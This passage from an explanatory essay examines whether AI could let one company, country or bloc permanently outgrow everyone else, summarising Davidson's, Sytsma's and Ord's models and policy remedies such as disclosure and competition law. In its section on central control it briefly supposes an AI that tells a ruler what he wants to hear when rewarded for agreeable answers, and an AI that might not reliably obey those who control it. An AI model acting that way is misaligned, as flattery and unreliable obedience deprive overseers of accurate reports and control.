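If two developers follow the same path six months apart and efficiency doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. If efficiency started doubling every month, the leader's AI would be 64 times as efficient. Ord warns that this widening gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

But the follower would still reach every level six months after the leader, and it would catch up if progress hit a ceiling. So acceleration alone doesn't make a lead permanent. The leader has to use its temporary advantage to get something the follower can't get six months later, such as most of the world's chips.

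A leader might try to keep its discoveries secret, but this could slow its own progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that sharing improvements can make a field's progress self-amplifying even when no single organization's progress would be on its own. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.6 further improvements at the company that made it and 0.3 at each of two competitors that learn about it. Each improvement then leads to 1.2 more in total, so progress builds on itself. If the companies stop sharing, each improvement leads to only 0.6 more and the process dies out. A single owner of all three companies could keep the full 1.2 by sharing internally, but a leader that only shut the others out could not.

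### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who also worked on the growth model, makes a bolder argument about countries. He calls the essay speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce still more output, so larger economies would grow faster. His illustration uses the equation:

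Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another, and they initially grow at 3% and 1.5% a year. After 30 years the first country's output is 11 times the second's, and after 33 years it is about 100 times.

Trade weakens the case for lasting dominance, because countries that trade freely grow together as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

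Davidson thinks AI could make the United States economically dominant. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the American share would rise from 25% to roughly 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

**Dependence on trade** is another obstacle. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and without the Dutch company ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print them. Davidson replies that losing trade would hurt everyone. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. That country could also reduce its dependence gradually, or get better terms by threatening to stop trading. If it were growing very fast,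 it would soon recover the lost output.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did when they caught up with richer countries. Even announcing a result can help followers. OpenAI introduced its o1 model with a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power to answer a question, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build. Followers can also take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

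Selling AI would spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by helping foreigners use their own factories and workers. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they helped build, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell this help, the German factory might keep most of the profit.

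To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending today's restrictions on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power might also try.

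Members of such an alliance would have reason to worry about being left behind themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the alliance together, and a single country could use its government to stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Even a leader might lose its position once technology stopped improving and others caught up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country with 90% of world output might collect most of the rest before anyone else could. It is unclear whether other countries would allow this.

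A country could gain lasting economic dominance without centralizing innovation. The United States could outgrow the rest of the world while hundreds of American companies competed with one another. Central control would mainly help keep technology from foreigners, because competing companies want to sell it.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson also considers whether one AI company could outgrow everyone else, because a company is easier to coordinate than a country and could more easily refuse sales that would help its competitors. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by automating its research before others did and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots.

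The company couldn't simply buy this capital. Davidson puts the rest of the world's stock at about $400 trillion. Even $1 trillion would be about 15 years of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2026 rate. The company would have to start with some capital and use it to build more.

Davidson generously assumes that the leading company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before another company matches its AI. If the capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion everyone else has. But he estimates that after AI can do everything people can, physical capital would double only about once a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months, less than half a percent of what everyone else has. The company would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.

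Davidson has since revised this part of the argument. He now thinks the calculation should start later, when automated research has already made AI software much better than the first AI to match people. Such AI might design factories and robots that reproduce much faster, so he considers the company's success more plausible than before. The revision doesn't include a new doubling time.

How long the monopoly lasts matters as much as the doubling time. If it lasted three years instead of nine months, capital would have to double only about every four months, though the rest of the world would also have three years to grow. The company would need land, energy and raw materials for its factories, and governments would have plenty of time to notice. Davidson expects governments to have strong national security reasons to intervene, and calls the outcome plausible but unlikely.

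The least certain part is how fast factories could reproduce. The physicist Damon Binder has argued that advanced AI would set off an "industrial explosion". A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder's analyses showed that such an explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

### When does a lead grow instead of fading?

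*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a model from RAND, an American policy research organization, that covers both growing and fading leads. The model tracks three gaps between a leading country or bloc and a follower: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have.

The gaps tend to shrink as the follower copies and invests, but each can also widen the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use provides experience that helps to improve the AI. If hardware is plentiful and AI does not directly speed up its own development, a lead grows when:

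a × b > m × n

Here m and n are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would fade by themselves, a is how much wider use adds to the quality gap each year, and b is how much better quality adds to the gap in use. Suppose both gaps would fade at 20% a year, so m × n is 0.04. If a and b are both 0.1, a × b is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, a × b is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the lead eventually grows by about 10% a year.

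When hardware is scarce, a leader can stay ahead by spending its higher AI income on more chips, which let it use its AI more widely and learn from the experience. The follower can't respond quickly because a chip factory takes about two and a half to six and a half years to build. Better AI may also speed up AI research directly, as in Ord's equation, so that the gap in quality widens by itself.

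Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The leader and follower converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made gaps that large more common but hardly changed how often they converged.

These shares depend heavily on the assumptions Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The parameter for how AI quality affects its own growth was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. A positive value makes a lead in quality reinforce itself, so this effect was built into roughly five-eighths of the runs. About 78% of those runs produced a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

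In the model, a lead can last without self-improving AI, though it seldom becomes extreme. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached a 100-fold gap without it, nearly all through reinvestment in hardware. According to a summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 100-fold gap typically took about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The toughest policy, which slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the cases with it. A policy aimed at keeping the leader's AI out of other markets did much worse in both. Acting earlier helped, but when AI improved itself, even the toughest policy then prevented only about a quarter of the extreme gaps.

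The model may overstate how common extreme gaps are, because in it catching up never gets easier as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up did get easier, fewer leads would keep growing, and those that did would level off at a large gap. The model also leaves out other countries, which might help the follower or sell it the leader's technology.

### Would central control become cheaper?

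Centralizing an economy has usually reduced innovation, as Frey's history of Soviet computing shows. Rulers who centralize have also depended on scientists and engineers they might not trust. A government needs these people to develop better weapons, medicines or chips, but they can emigrate, leak secrets or refuse to cooperate. This gives rulers a reason to allow them some independence.

If automated research gave a government enough AI scientists, it would lose less when human scientists left. Hayek's argument about local knowledge is also a practical reason for rulers to leave many decisions to others. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right that AI can move this knowledge to headquarters, governments and companies would both have less reason to delegate. Davidson describes an extreme case in which a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the government and the wider economy.

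Automation could also make company leaders less dependent on their staff. The debates at OpenAI and Anthropic that Mills reported took place because employees knew about unreleased models and disagreed about what to do with them. A company that automated those employees' jobs would have fewer people who could object, resign or warn a journalist. This could happen even if its leaders weren't seeking more power, since replacing expensive researchers with cheaper AI would be an ordinary business decision.

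However, a ruler also has to consider what freer countries could do with the same AI. Suppose a centralized economy and a competitive one start at the same size, and without AI they grow at 1% and 3% a year. After 30 years the centralized economy is 44% smaller. Now suppose AI raises these rates to 7% and 10%. After 30 years the centralized country is much richer than it would have been without AI, but its economy is 56% smaller than the competitive one. That might satisfy a ruler who only wants to stay in power at home, but it might not satisfy one who fears a foreign army.

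Automating research might not end dependence on people, since automated laboratories still need technicians, supplies and repairs, and drug trials need patients. A government might also come to depend on foreign chipmakers or AI companies instead of its own scientists, and those companies could cut it off. It could reduce this risk by downloading open-weight models, but it would still need chips to run them.

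Rulers also need to know when their plans are failing. Officials in a dictatorship often tell their superiors what they want to hear, and an AI that learned from those officials' reports could repeat their mistakes. It might also make new ones if the ruler rewarded it for agreeable answers. A government could instead use AI to audit its officials, but it would have to accept unwelcome findings.

Power that depends on fewer people may also be easier to steal. A general who wanted to take over a large research institute today would need the cooperation of thousands of scientists. To take over an automated one, he might need only the few people who control the AI. Those people would become very powerful, and the AI might not reliably obey any of them. A cautious ruler could therefore decide to keep several separate research organizations, even if that made research somewhat less efficient.

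### What could keep a lead from lasting?

Governments could respond before a company's AI pulls far ahead, while the company is keeping that AI to itself, or when it starts to take over other industries. Acting early has a drawback, because many leads would fade anyway. In about half of Sytsma's runs the gap never became extreme, and a government that restricted every leader would have slowed useful research in those cases too.

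Disclosure would help governments recognize a growing lead. Companies could report how much of their research is done by AI, how much computing power it uses and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. They could also report how quickly their software is becoming more efficient. Tadepalli finds that knowing this rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress can keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

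Reports take staff time, and companies may choose flattering measures, such as lines of code. Publishing the details would also help competitors, including hostile governments, as OpenAI's graph did. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of that risk, but outside researchers couldn't check them. Disclosure also won't reduce a lead unless somebody is willing to act on it.

A law could prevent a company from being the only one to use its best models by requiring it to offer each model to independent researchers within, for example, six months of first using it internally. While AI's efficiency doubles once a year, that delay would leave outsiders only slightly behind. If efficiency doubled every month, outsiders would be using models 64 times less efficient than the company's own, so the permitted delay would have to shrink as progress accelerated.

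The main risk of giving others access is misuse, since a model that helps to design vaccines might also help to design weapons. Anthropic already limits Mythos 5 to trusted partners for similar reasons. If an independent body chose the partners, the company couldn't exclude its competitors, but that body would have great influence over who could do research. Access would also make the model easier to copy through distillation, which would spread its capabilities faster but give companies less reason to spend billions on the next model.

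Competition law could help prevent a company from using better AI to gain control of other industries. Regulators could block an AI company from buying drug companies or from signing contracts that kept its competitors out of laboratories. They could also require it to license its inventions. Licensing alone might not be enough, since it did little for telecommunications while Bell still dominated that market.

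A company that built its own factories would be harder to stop. Merger rules don't apply when a company grows without buying other companies, and American law generally allows a firm to become dominant by having better products. The courts are also slow. The government sued AT&T in 1974, and the breakup took effect ten years later, while the company in Davidson's example would have needed nine months.

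Breaking up a leading AI company would remove the gains from combining its data and results. But if research is hard to parallelize, its successors might together do almost as much of it as the original company could. A break-up could also help a foreign competitor with a similar model take the lead, so a government worried about both outcomes would have to weigh that risk against the risk of leaving the company dominant.

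Public computing would help researchers who have good ideas but can't afford to test them. A government could buy chips and let universities, start-ups and charities use them, as the Genesis Mission does on a small scale. Running existing models on these chips would be far cheaper than training new ones to compete with the leading companies. But more chips would not give researchers access to the best models if companies withheld them.

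Chips are scarce, so a government that bought many of them would raise the price for everyone else, including the smaller companies it wanted to help. Officials would also have to decide who could use the computers. If a single committee made every decision, it could reject a researcher like Carlson as easily as a company could. Dividing the computing time among several independent panels would reduce that risk, but the panels would also fund more bad projects.
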